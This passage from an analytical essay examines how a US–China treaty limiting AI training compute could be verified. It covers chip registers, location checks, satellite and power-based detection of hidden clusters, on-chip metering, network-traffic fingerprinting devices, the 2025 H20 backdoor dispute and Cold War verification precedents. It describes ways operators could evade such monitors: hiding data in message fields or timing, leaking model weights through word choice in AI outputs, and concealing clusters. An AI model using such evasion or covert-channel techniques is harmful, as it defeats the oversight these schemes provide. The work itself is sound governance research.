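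The two tasks also differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement could not stop smuggling completely, and that the aim was to detect and disrupt the large rings. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If location checks had caught 60 per cent of them, export officials could have called the programme a success, but more than 180,000 would have gone undetected. If 180,000 chips about as fast as H100s were connected in one cluster, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 16 days.

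That estimate is uncertain. Feldgoise said it made a big difference whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling was undetected. If it is 50 per cent, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if it is 90 per cent, the total is ten times as much. An export official can start with the known cases, but an inspector who has to certify that a country is below a limit needs a reliable figure for the total.

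### What a treaty could reuse

Parts of an export system, such as a reliable identity for each chip, would still save treaty designers work. If every chip has its own protected key and a certificate from its manufacturer, an owner cannot show inspectors the same chip twice and have it counted as two. Nvidia's chips already have this. Huawei's would need an equivalent, and each government would have to accept certificates from the other country's manufacturer.

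Signed reporting can also be reused. A later system could include more in each reply, such as the number of operations since the last report, though the software and hardware that produced that number would be new and harder to protect. Officials would also have procedures for failed checks. Huizenga's text allows a rule under which companies would tell the Commerce Department if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a check still could not confirm that a chip was where it should be.

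The register may be the most useful part. Huizenga's text would authorise the department to record the location and current user of every exported chip the Act covers, and to require designers, manufacturers and sellers to provide the information. IAPS's original proposal recommended combining location checks with a central register. Without a register, an inspector wouldn't know that an unresponsive chip exists. If a register lists 100,000 chips at a site and 99,500 respond, the inspector can ask about the other 500 by serial number. Some will have failed and others will be in storage, but the owner can be made to produce them.

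The Act's register would cover only exported chips, though the Secretary could require manufacturers to supply information about them. A treaty register would have to start earlier in a chip's life and count every chip made, wherever it went. The manufacturer knows how many usable chips it has made, including any that a designer leaves off its declaration. O'Gara and colleagues note that production of advanced AI chips is highly concentrated and that the Taiwanese company TSMC is the main manufacturer, so much of the count for American designs could come from one firm. Chips made in China would need a separate count at Chinese factories.

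Location checks would be more useful under an agreement about where chips are kept. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that they could eventually support international agreements that reserve advanced AI hardware for those who follow responsible standards. Two governments could similarly agree to keep their most powerful chips in declared data centres. A landmark server beside each data centre could then test compliance directly, because a chip moved to an undeclared site 500 km away could no longer reply in time unless someone had extracted its key.

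## What a compute-limit treaty would need, and how soon it could be ready

A landmark server can confirm that a declared chip has stayed near its data centre. To enforce a compute limit, inspectors would also have to learn what that chip was calculating, where newly made chips went, and whether the other side had undeclared chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight published proposals for controlling AI hardware along these lines, then asked how small a computing site could become before each kind of measure stopped working. The proposals mostly focus on chips that inspectors already know about, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

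### Finding hidden chips

About 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide, according to figures Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch has identified the facilities that house about 3 million of them (15 per cent). It looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a government with its own intelligence sources should find more.

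Ownership of chips is easier to establish than their location. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and probably far too high, since one party would have to hold every untraced chip to reach it.

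Satellites can pick out a large AI data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 MW, and removing that much heat takes cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

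Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable only for data centres above about 10 MW. Their main evidence is an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which, in its test sample, found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

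Electricity records have a similar limit. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, but a load that small resembles those of millions of ordinary businesses. Even very large loads can be ambiguous, because a cryptocurrency mine's steady demand looks much like an AI data centre's. US officials have identified 137 such mines, some drawing up to 500 MW.

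These estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed clusters with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be hard to hide.

The lower the limit, the smaller the hidden cluster that could break it. At the speed assumed earlier, a cheat would need about 8,000 H100s to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, which is close to the size that satellites can find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far lower limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building superintelligent AI with current methods would probably kill everyone. About 80 H100s could break their limit in a year, and those would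 fit in the container.

A treaty that began with a high limit might have to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, to keep prohibiting the same capability, negotiators would have to lower the limit from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training, partly to slow this decline.

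The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each government 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Officials could use sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with people who build data centres, while foreign inspectors oversaw the process. These powers should work well against a company hiding chips from its government, but they are of little use when the government itself is hiding them. Scher and colleagues call the possibility of a secret national project a significant challenge, and rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites to address it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

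### Following new chips from the factory

The search for hidden chips would be hardest at the start. If inspectors could then account for every new chip, a hidden stock could not grow, and it would shrink as its chips wore out. AI chips typically last only a few years.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The MIRI draft would have inspectors track each chip from the factory to its installation in a declared data centre. Any factory where inspectors could not do this would have to stop making AI chips.

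China's own chip industry is a partial exception to this concentration. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it already produces some notable AI chips, but still think monitoring production is feasible. Samar Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, is more worried. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari warns that new verification hardware may take about as long to develop as the present concentration lasts, so governments might no longer be able to require it through a handful of manufacturers by the time it was ready.

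### Watching what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether any of the chips are training a forbidden model. They can count chips during a visit but cannot see what the chips are computing. They therefore need either outward signs of what the chips are doing or records that the operator cannot easily falsify.

Electricity use is the simplest sign of a large training run, but climate simulations and other heavy computing also draw a great deal of power for weeks. Classifiers that combine power readings with network traffic and chip activity can do better. Ansari reports that they have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work, as a government breaking a treaty would.

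Inspectors could instead limit how much data the cables between chips can carry. During most large training runs, chips must exchange large model updates, whereas chips answering customers mainly send text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and connections out of it that are too slow for ordinary training. Inspectors could check this arrangement without reading the operator's code, and it needs only minor changes to existing equipment.

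Developers are learning to train models with less communication, which weakens communication limits. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that communication limits might do little to slow reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

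On-chip metering would count operations directly. Ansari describes three designs:

- Manufacturers could adapt the counters already on Nvidia's H100. This would be the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and software can reach them.
- Thousands of tiny security circuits could each control an essential part of the chip. Each would hold an allowance that fell as the chip worked, and would stop its part of the chip when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.
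- An enclosed processor could monitor the chip, as in Aarne and Petrie's design.

Ansari found no working prototype of a meter built for this purpose. A meter also would not distinguish training a model from using it to answer customers, because it would record the same total for 10<sup>20</sup> operations of either kind. Inspectors would still need to know which model the operations belonged to.

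Proof of training is meant to supply that information. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. Inspectors receive a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, choose a few intervals, and repeat the training from one copy to the next. If the results match, the developer probably trained the model as declared. Ansari puts this method in the research stage because its protocols are still immature. The method also can't detect a model that the developer never declared.

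Inspectors could look for undeclared work on known chips by accounting for the chips' time, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator declares work that used 7 million of them, and inspectors confirm the declaration by re-running a sample. The chips could have performed about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in the other 200,000 chip-hours. Four such months would be enough to exceed a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, though one would not, so inspectors would have to keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours.

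Re-running declared work also requires the operator to hand over code, data and models that may be worth billions. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running it in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

### The Oxford scheme

Harack and colleagues build their scheme around such a data centre, which the parties would use only for sensitive checks. A check would have four steps:

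1. While an ordinary data centre works, special hardware produces cryptographic commitments (the short strings also proposed for weapons' records) to the code, data and models involved.
2. The other government receives the strings and nothing else.
3. Later, the operator sends the original material to the neutral data centre in encrypted form. Computers there confirm that it matches the strings.
4. Programs test whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

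The scheme can use either of two kinds of hardware to produce the strings. One is confidential computing, which combines remote attestation with features that keep data private during a calculation. Because leading chips already have these features, Harack and colleagues think governments could quickly apply this version to an important share of the world's AI computing. But Ansari reports that the H100's version does not yet cover a workload spread over several chips, and a large training run uses thousands. Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will remove this restriction.

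The other kind is narrow-purpose hardware that sits on the data centre's network and produces commitments to everything that passes through the cables. It would be easier to make jointly than a new chip feature, and it could work with chips from Nvidia, Huawei or any other maker. Harack and colleagues suggest the parties might use both kinds at once, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

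Both versions would need inspectors to examine all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously, using people and cameras, because the commitments would not cover anything sent through a cable the inspectors had missed. The scheme reduces how much inspectors need to know about the computations, but they would still need access to the building.

### Recording traffic without a shared processor

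*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a machine-learning conference paper, presents an engineering design for a device that would sit on every data cable between an AI data centre and the outside world and record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The design is unusual because it contains no processor that both sides have to trust.

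Each side instead supplies some of the components and watches what the other side's components do. They can do this with passive optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that send part of a beam of light down a second fibre, so one side can copy a signal without being able to change it. The operator sees every fingerprint that goes to the inspector and can calculate it independently, which ensures the inspector receives no secrets along with it.

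The inspector has the opposite worry, that the operator might hide information in traffic that looks innocent. Internet messages have technical fields that can hold almost any number, and the operator could encode information in these or in the gaps between messages. The device therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases messages on a fixed schedule. To stop either side from choosing the numbers, each commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

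The operator keeps the full traffic, and the inspector keeps the fingerprints. At any later time, the inspector can pick a fingerprint and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. A small sample goes a long way. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles.

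The device is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it cannot prevent the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues think the largest remaining gap is in the AI's own answers, because several words are usually acceptable at each point, and the choice among them can carry a little hidden information. They estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits for each word or word fragment. In the worst case, where the operator controls every answer, 200,000 chips working at full capacity would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that always gives exactly the same answer to the same input could close most of the gap, and some developers have begun to build it.

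Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. They think the design could serve data centres with more than 100,000 chips, but this is still a projection. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built hardware that performs similar cleaning at that speed. Someone would also have to make sure that the operator couldn't send signals out another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post about Cankaya's wider plan, reports his caution that many parts of it still need extensive work.

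### What could begin at once

Ansari's study sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use:

- **Usable now:** physical inspection, rough monitoring of electricity use, cloud companies' billing records, analysis of trade data, and workload classifiers where the operator cooperates.
- **Needing engineering but no basic research:** a chip register, location checks by software, commercial forms of remote attestation, and external limits on the size of a cluster.
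- **Needing research and development:** on-chip metering, proof of training, the enclosed monitoring processor, off-switches built into chips, and attestation that could withstand a government's attack.
- **Speculative:** cryptographic locks that several governments would have to open before a training run could start, and communication limits built into the chips themselves.

He concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. This is well supported for on-chip features but less certain for a treaty as a whole, because his list omits devices that fingerprint network traffic, which Harack and colleagues consider the faster route. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that researchers are now developing pilot verification systems, so some of these ratings may change.

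MIRI sounds much more optimistic, at least about inspections. Its *Summary*, a 2026 introduction to Scher and Thiergart's report, says that visits by international inspectors to find and count chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras "could be implemented almost immediately with current technology". Ansari agrees that inspection is usable now. The *Summary* does not say that inspectors could immediately establish what the chips were calculating, and Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first.

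AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that greater access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the operator's records and question its engineers needs less verification technology. The article compares starting an unapproved training run under such conditions to taking off without the air-traffic controller noticing. This is plausible for a commercial data centre with hundreds of staff, but less convincing for a military site, where the staff would have strong reasons to keep quiet and the government would be least willing to let inspectors look around.

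The number of inspectors needed looks manageable. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Putting two at every data centre in the world above 10 MW would take at most about 2,650 people, on the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, though keeping watch day and night would take several times as many. Equipment would help them, as it does at nuclear sites, which the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

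### Switching off what nobody can check

Article VII of the MIRI draft, which covers the use of chips, deals with the missing technology. It allows continuous verification through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, and re-running of declared work. If these methods together cannot give enough assurance about a group of chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

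This rule would let a treaty take effect before the hardware was ready, but chip owners would bear much of the cost. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips lose their value evenly over four years, leaving them idle would cost their owner roughly $15 million a week. The owner would have a strong reason to pay for a device that allowed the chips to run again, especially one that a small team might be able to demonstrate in a few months. After an agreement, some demand for verification hardware could therefore come from companies as well as governments.

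Article VII also permits remote deactivation, as one of several optional methods. Devices on the chips may include capabilities "that allow the Executive Council to disable chips if compliance cannot be verified". The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it could act. Under the draft, it seems that neither country could disable the other's chips against its will, although the two could act together against a third.

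For the first few years, the provision would probably have little effect. According to Ansari, off-switches that could resist a determined owner are still at the research stage, so inspectors would have to rely on cutting the electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be reliable once all the chips were in known buildings, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Someone would then have to monitor the facility to make sure nobody turned the power back on.

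### How long new hardware would take

New chip features would take by far the longest. Ansari estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have them. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for development, assuming the chips must resist a government that would face serious consequences if caught, and cite about four years for the new chips to spread. These estimates agree partly because both come from the 2024 CNAS report on governable chips. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since that report, so governments should probably count the years from when serious work begins.

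If the two governments agreed on a limit in December 2026 and ordered new chip features the same day, Ansari's figures suggest the features would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Making them a condition for the treaty to take effect would therefore delay it for most of a decade.

New chips would not solve the problem of old ones either. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and that every new chip had the feature. After four years, 15 out of 16 chips would have it, but about 20 million, minus any that had worn out, would not. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the total. Inspectors would have to keep monitoring the old chips by other means until their owners destroyed them.

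Retrofitting existing chips could shorten the wait. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the enclosed monitoring processor in less than two years, then attach it to those chips. Scher and colleagues expect the fitting to take one to two years if the parties already know where the chips are. The table compares these estimates with those for simpler measures.

| What the parties would order | How soon | Source | Main uncertainty |
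|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Almost immediately | MIRI | Whether governments grant access |
| Move larger clusters into declared sites | 120 days from entry into force | Scher and colleagues | Chips that a government hides |
| Fingerprinting devices on network cables | Several months at best | Harack and colleagues | Untested at full scale |
| Monitoring processors fitted to existing chips | Up to two years to design and test, then one to two years to fit | Scher and Thiergart; Scher and colleagues | Resistance to tampering |
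| New chips with built-in metering | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread | Ansari | No working prototype |

A sudden agreement would therefore create demand for inspectors, cameras and power meters in its first weeks, and for network devices soon afterwards. If the agreement lasted, demand for retrofits would follow. Nvidia and Huawei might receive a specification for future chips, but they would not be the main suppliers of verification equipment for several years. They could become important suppliers sooner if the parties chose the version of the Oxford scheme that uses confidential computing. Governments would then have a reason to require features that some chips already have, and a manufacturer whose chips lacked them would have a reason to add them.

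Slow negotiations would leave more time to develop new chips. The United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years to negotiate their first strategic arms treaties. If talks on a compute limit lasted that long, and governments paid for chip development from the start, engineers might finish a design by the time the leaders signed, but the world's data centres would still be full of older chips.

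## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept each other's devices

Under a treaty limiting compute, each government would rely on inspection equipment inside the other's data centres. Either could refuse to install the equipment, even if engineers had finished it in time. The closest evidence of how China might react is a 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip. Chinese officials and state media objected to some of the same functions that treaty designers want, though no treaty was at stake and nobody has shown that the H20 contained a tracking device.

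### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for Chinese customers, to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and let sales resume in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the chip, meaning hidden ways around its security controls. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that Nvidia had to explain the risks and submit supporting material.

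*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) translates the regulator's reasons for the summons. The regulator said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, but it did not describe a flaw in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". Geopolitechs concluded that American plans for location checks were the main reason for the summons. The proposals alone had put existing chips under suspicion, even though the Chip Security Act had not moved since its introduction in May and the White House had only recommended that officials explore the idea.

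People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, kept up the pressure on Nvidia by calling for "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). On 10 August, Yuyuantiantan, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), which explained how a backdoor might work. For example, it said, a circuit in the H20's power supply could shut the chip down after 500 hours of use, or a routine software update could carry a hidden instruction. The article then discussed *Secure, Governable Chips*, the CNAS report that treats export controls as an early use for features that could later support treaties. It presented the report as an American design for controlling other countries' chips and listed four functions: expiring licences, location checks, restrictions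 on use and "usage monitoring".

A compute limit would need usage monitoring more than any other function. The article described hardware that records a chip's training tasks and computing load so that users can show they are following American rules. An inspector enforcing a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would want nearly the same record. But the article did not consider having American chips report to China as well. The article is therefore good evidence that Beijing would resist American monitoring, but much weaker evidence that it would resist mutual monitoring.

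In a statement of 5 August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and compared a built-in off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Yuyuantiantan claimed that Clipper's failure had taught Washington to install backdoors quietly.

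Nvidia could not easily have supplied the proof that People's Daily wanted, even if its denial was true, because nobody can feasibly check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip. The claim about mature technology does not settle whether Nvidia's existing chips have a backdoor either. Nvidia privately assured Congressman Bill Foster that it could add tracking, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports, but being able to add it to future chips does not mean Nvidia hid it in earlier ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, was "skeptical" that Nvidia had built in a deliberate backdoor, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

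H20 sales fell far short of Nvidia's expectations during the campaign. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, most strongly for government and national security work. In August Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if political obstacles cleared, Fortune (2025) reported, but it sold about $50 million worth, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Washington may be partly responsible for the shortfall, since by late August it had not published the rule under which it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in September the Chinese regulator told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX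 Pro 6000D.

### Security objection or industrial policy

Chinese officials may have feared that the United States could track or disable the chips, or they may have found the backdoor claim useful for protecting Huawei and gaining something to trade in negotiations. If they were worried about backdoors, they would keep the chips out of sensitive work and relax the rules once experts had examined them. If they were protecting domestic industry, they would relax the rules when domestic chips ran short, even without an examination.

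Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy the more powerful H200, but Chinese authorities were slow to let it in. By July 2026 they planned to let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek make limited purchases, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), which attributed the change partly to soaring demand for AI processors. The companies could use the chips only for training and were to prefer Chinese processors for serving customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *China Could Reportedly Let BABA, ByteDance, DeepSeek Buy NVDA H200 Chips*. Goel notes in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Chinese companies were already using more domestic chips to serve customers but still relied mostly on Nvidia for training. The rule therefore protected Chinese manufacturers in the market where they could compete.

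Another condition fits the security explanation better. Beijing told the companies to process only public data on the chips, not sensitive customer information. That would limit what someone could steal through a backdoor, but it would not prevent a remote shutdown. Officials still let the companies train advanced models on the chips, so they seem to have accepted that risk while computing power was short.

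Both motives were probably real. China appears willing to accept the security risk for a limited number of chips in less sensitive work. Goel reports that by August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had cleared Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted most of the chips kept outside the mainland. A treaty could not confine its monitors to unimportant sites in this way, because a compute limit has to cover the most important data centres.

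The H20 complaint also left room for bargaining because it took the form of a summons, which carries no penalty under Chinese law. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much harsher. In 2023 the regulator took 51 days to rule that the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed one, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. By choosing a summons during trade talks, Chinese officials could make the American tracking plans look damaging and still relent later.

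### What American data centres would have to admit

Washington has similar fears about Chinese equipment. Congress has barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment since 2019 because lawmakers feared Beijing could spy through it. No American agency seems to have said publicly whether it would accept a Chinese-designed monitor in an AI data centre, but such a monitor could give access to more sensitive information than a phone mast does.

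An AI developer's most valuable secret is usually its model's parameters, or weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Some cloud companies that host such models also work for the Pentagon, whose officials might object to a monitor even if the developer agreed.

A limit on how fast the monitor could send data would protect the model's weights. Copying a one-terabyte model (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) over a link that carried 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years. But the same link could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second, and a single bit could reveal whether a military customer was using the site that night. The data centre's owner would therefore need to know what every bit meant, as well as how many were sent.

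*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that current approaches to mutual verification would require so much transparency that they could harm national security and pass technology to a rival. It proposes an enclosed monitoring processor to act as a trusted third party, but American agencies would still have to trust the processor and would need a strong reason to take the risk. Aarne and Petrie, who worked out the international uses of this design, write that the proposal generally rests on the idea that some AI may prove as powerful and dangerous as nuclear technology. Trump has said he is reluctant to open up the American lead, which suggests that he would need persuading.

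### Certification and authentication

An inspection device must assure the host that it leaks no secrets, which arms control specialists call certification, and assure the inspector that its reports are accurate, which they call authentication.

If Washington writes the software for a workload monitor in a Chinese data centre and holds the keys, it has good reason to believe the monitor's reports. But China cannot tell what else the monitor is sending, so the device fails certification. If China does both instead, it can be confident that nothing leaks, but the device fails authentication because Washington cannot tell whether the reports are true. As long as one side controls the device, building it better will not solve both problems.

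Governments can let each other examine the equipment, but the country examining it could tamper with it. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, a country that brought its own inspection equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle the equipment in an eight-hour examination while inspectors watched, and kept it in a facility it controlled between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes certification as a prime opportunity for the host to tamper. The paper proposes feeding the equipment randomised inputs and looking for changes in how it responds, but still describes authentication as an open problem in arms control.

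Random selection makes a hidden bug riskier for whoever plants it. Suppose the inspectors deliver ten supposedly identical devices, and the host picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart. If the inspectors have bugged one device, the host has a one in ten chance of installing it. Otherwise the host takes it apart and can find the bug. If they have bugged more than one, the host will take apart at least one of them. This works only if the host can recognise a bug, which is much easier in a simple device than in a leading-edge chip with billions of transistors.

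A device can also leak secrets through the signatures on its messages. During the Cold War, researchers studied sensors that would tell Moscow how many missiles the United States had placed in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The sensors would sign their messages so that Moscow could check that Washington hadn't forged them. The researchers discovered that such signatures could carry extra information that nobody could detect. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo out of 1,000 (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024), so a sensor that appeared only to count missiles could have shown Moscow which silos to target.

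One solution was for each party to supply its own part of the authentication. A forger would have to defeat every part, so each party has to trust only the one it supplied. The message itself does not need to be secret. Cankaya and colleagues take a similar approach in their device for fingerprinting network traffic, which uses components and random numbers from both sides.

### Sealed seismic stations, 1962–63

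Washington and Moscow came close to accepting jointly supervised devices on their own territory in 1962. They were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the main obstacle was that distant instruments could not always tell underground explosions from earthquakes. In September, scientists from both blocs discussed unstaffed seismic stations at the Pugwash conference in London. Khrushchev (1962) raised the idea in a letter to Kennedy on 28 September, saying he wanted an agreement that would remove American doubts. People called the stations "black boxes", although American officials had in mind large underground vaults, sealed between inspectors' visits.

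In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy replied that the automatic seismic stations might make agreement easier, but that his scientists thought it would take many more than two or three. In December Khrushchev suggested three sites in the Soviet Union. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) objected that all three lay outside the most active earthquake zones and would do little to show that a suspicious tremor was natural. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent. He also suggested that American or international observers visit periodically and set portable seismometers on the stations' own pedestals. The observers could then have compared the two sets of readings to check that nobody had altered the station, which is a simple form of authentication.

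Khrushchev agreed in January 1963 to move two of the stations. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that the two sides then discussed stations in both countries. The Soviet negotiators proposed three in the United States, in South Carolina, New Mexico and Washington State. The Americans suggested possible sites for ten, many of them beside existing American stations, so that data from the new stations could be used to check data from the existing ones. They expected the equipment in the two countries to be "more or less the same". Each station would store two or three months of data for courier-inspectors to collect. By the end of the month, the negotiators had exchanged measurements of background noise at possible sites, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

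Both governments had accepted the device in principle within four months, but they could not agree on the terms. Moscow thought three stations in each country were enough. Washington wanted at least seven to ten in the Soviet Union, several of them in western Russia, according to *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet representative in Geneva also hinted at objections to "complicated" methods of supervision.

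The larger disagreement was over visits by inspectors, which the stations could reduce but not replace. At congressional hearings that March, witnesses estimated that 75 Soviet earthquakes a year would go unidentified without data from automatic or other additional stations. They expected the automatic stations to improve identification by 15 to 60 per cent. If that applied to the 75, between 30 and 64 would still have gone unidentified. Washington wanted seven inspections a year to investigate such cases, down from the eight to ten it had requested earlier. Moscow offered two or three, partly because it was concerned about espionage. The treaty that followed in August did not cover underground tests.

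Under a compute limit, Washington and Beijing might agree on a monitor for declared data centres and still disagree about how many suspected sites inspectors could visit. Better monitors could reduce the number of visits needed, but they would not find a hidden cluster.

### Trying the equipment before agreeing, 1988

A quarter of a century later, the two governments tested each other's methods before they settled the terms of verification. They had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons but had not ratified it. In the 1980s they disagreed over how to measure the size of an explosion. Washington wanted to place a cable in the ground near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it, while Moscow preferred seismic readings taken farther away. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country exploded one bomb at its own test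 site and let the other's scientists measure it there.

The cable was difficult to certify because it might pick up electrical signals that revealed the weapon's design. In 1990, the two governments adopted rules that allowed the host to block such signals and provided for both cable and seismic measurements. With those rules in place, they ratified the treaty that year.

van der Vink and Paine, in a history of these negotiations, conclude that they produced new procedures, changed attitudes about Soviet compliance and set useful precedents. They also accuse opponents of a full test ban of exaggerating the uncertainty in American monitoring so that testing could continue. The same could happen with chips. A government that does not want a compute limit could keep finding faults in the monitoring device, and some of those faults would be real.

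The experiment worked partly because each host knew the size of the bomb it had exploded and could check the visitors' result. An American and a Chinese laboratory could run a similar test without a treaty. Each would train a model of no commercial value using a known number of operations, and the other country's instruments would estimate that number. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, discusses this kind of "demonstrative verification" for weapons and space security.

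### A green light that inspectors could not check, 1996–2002

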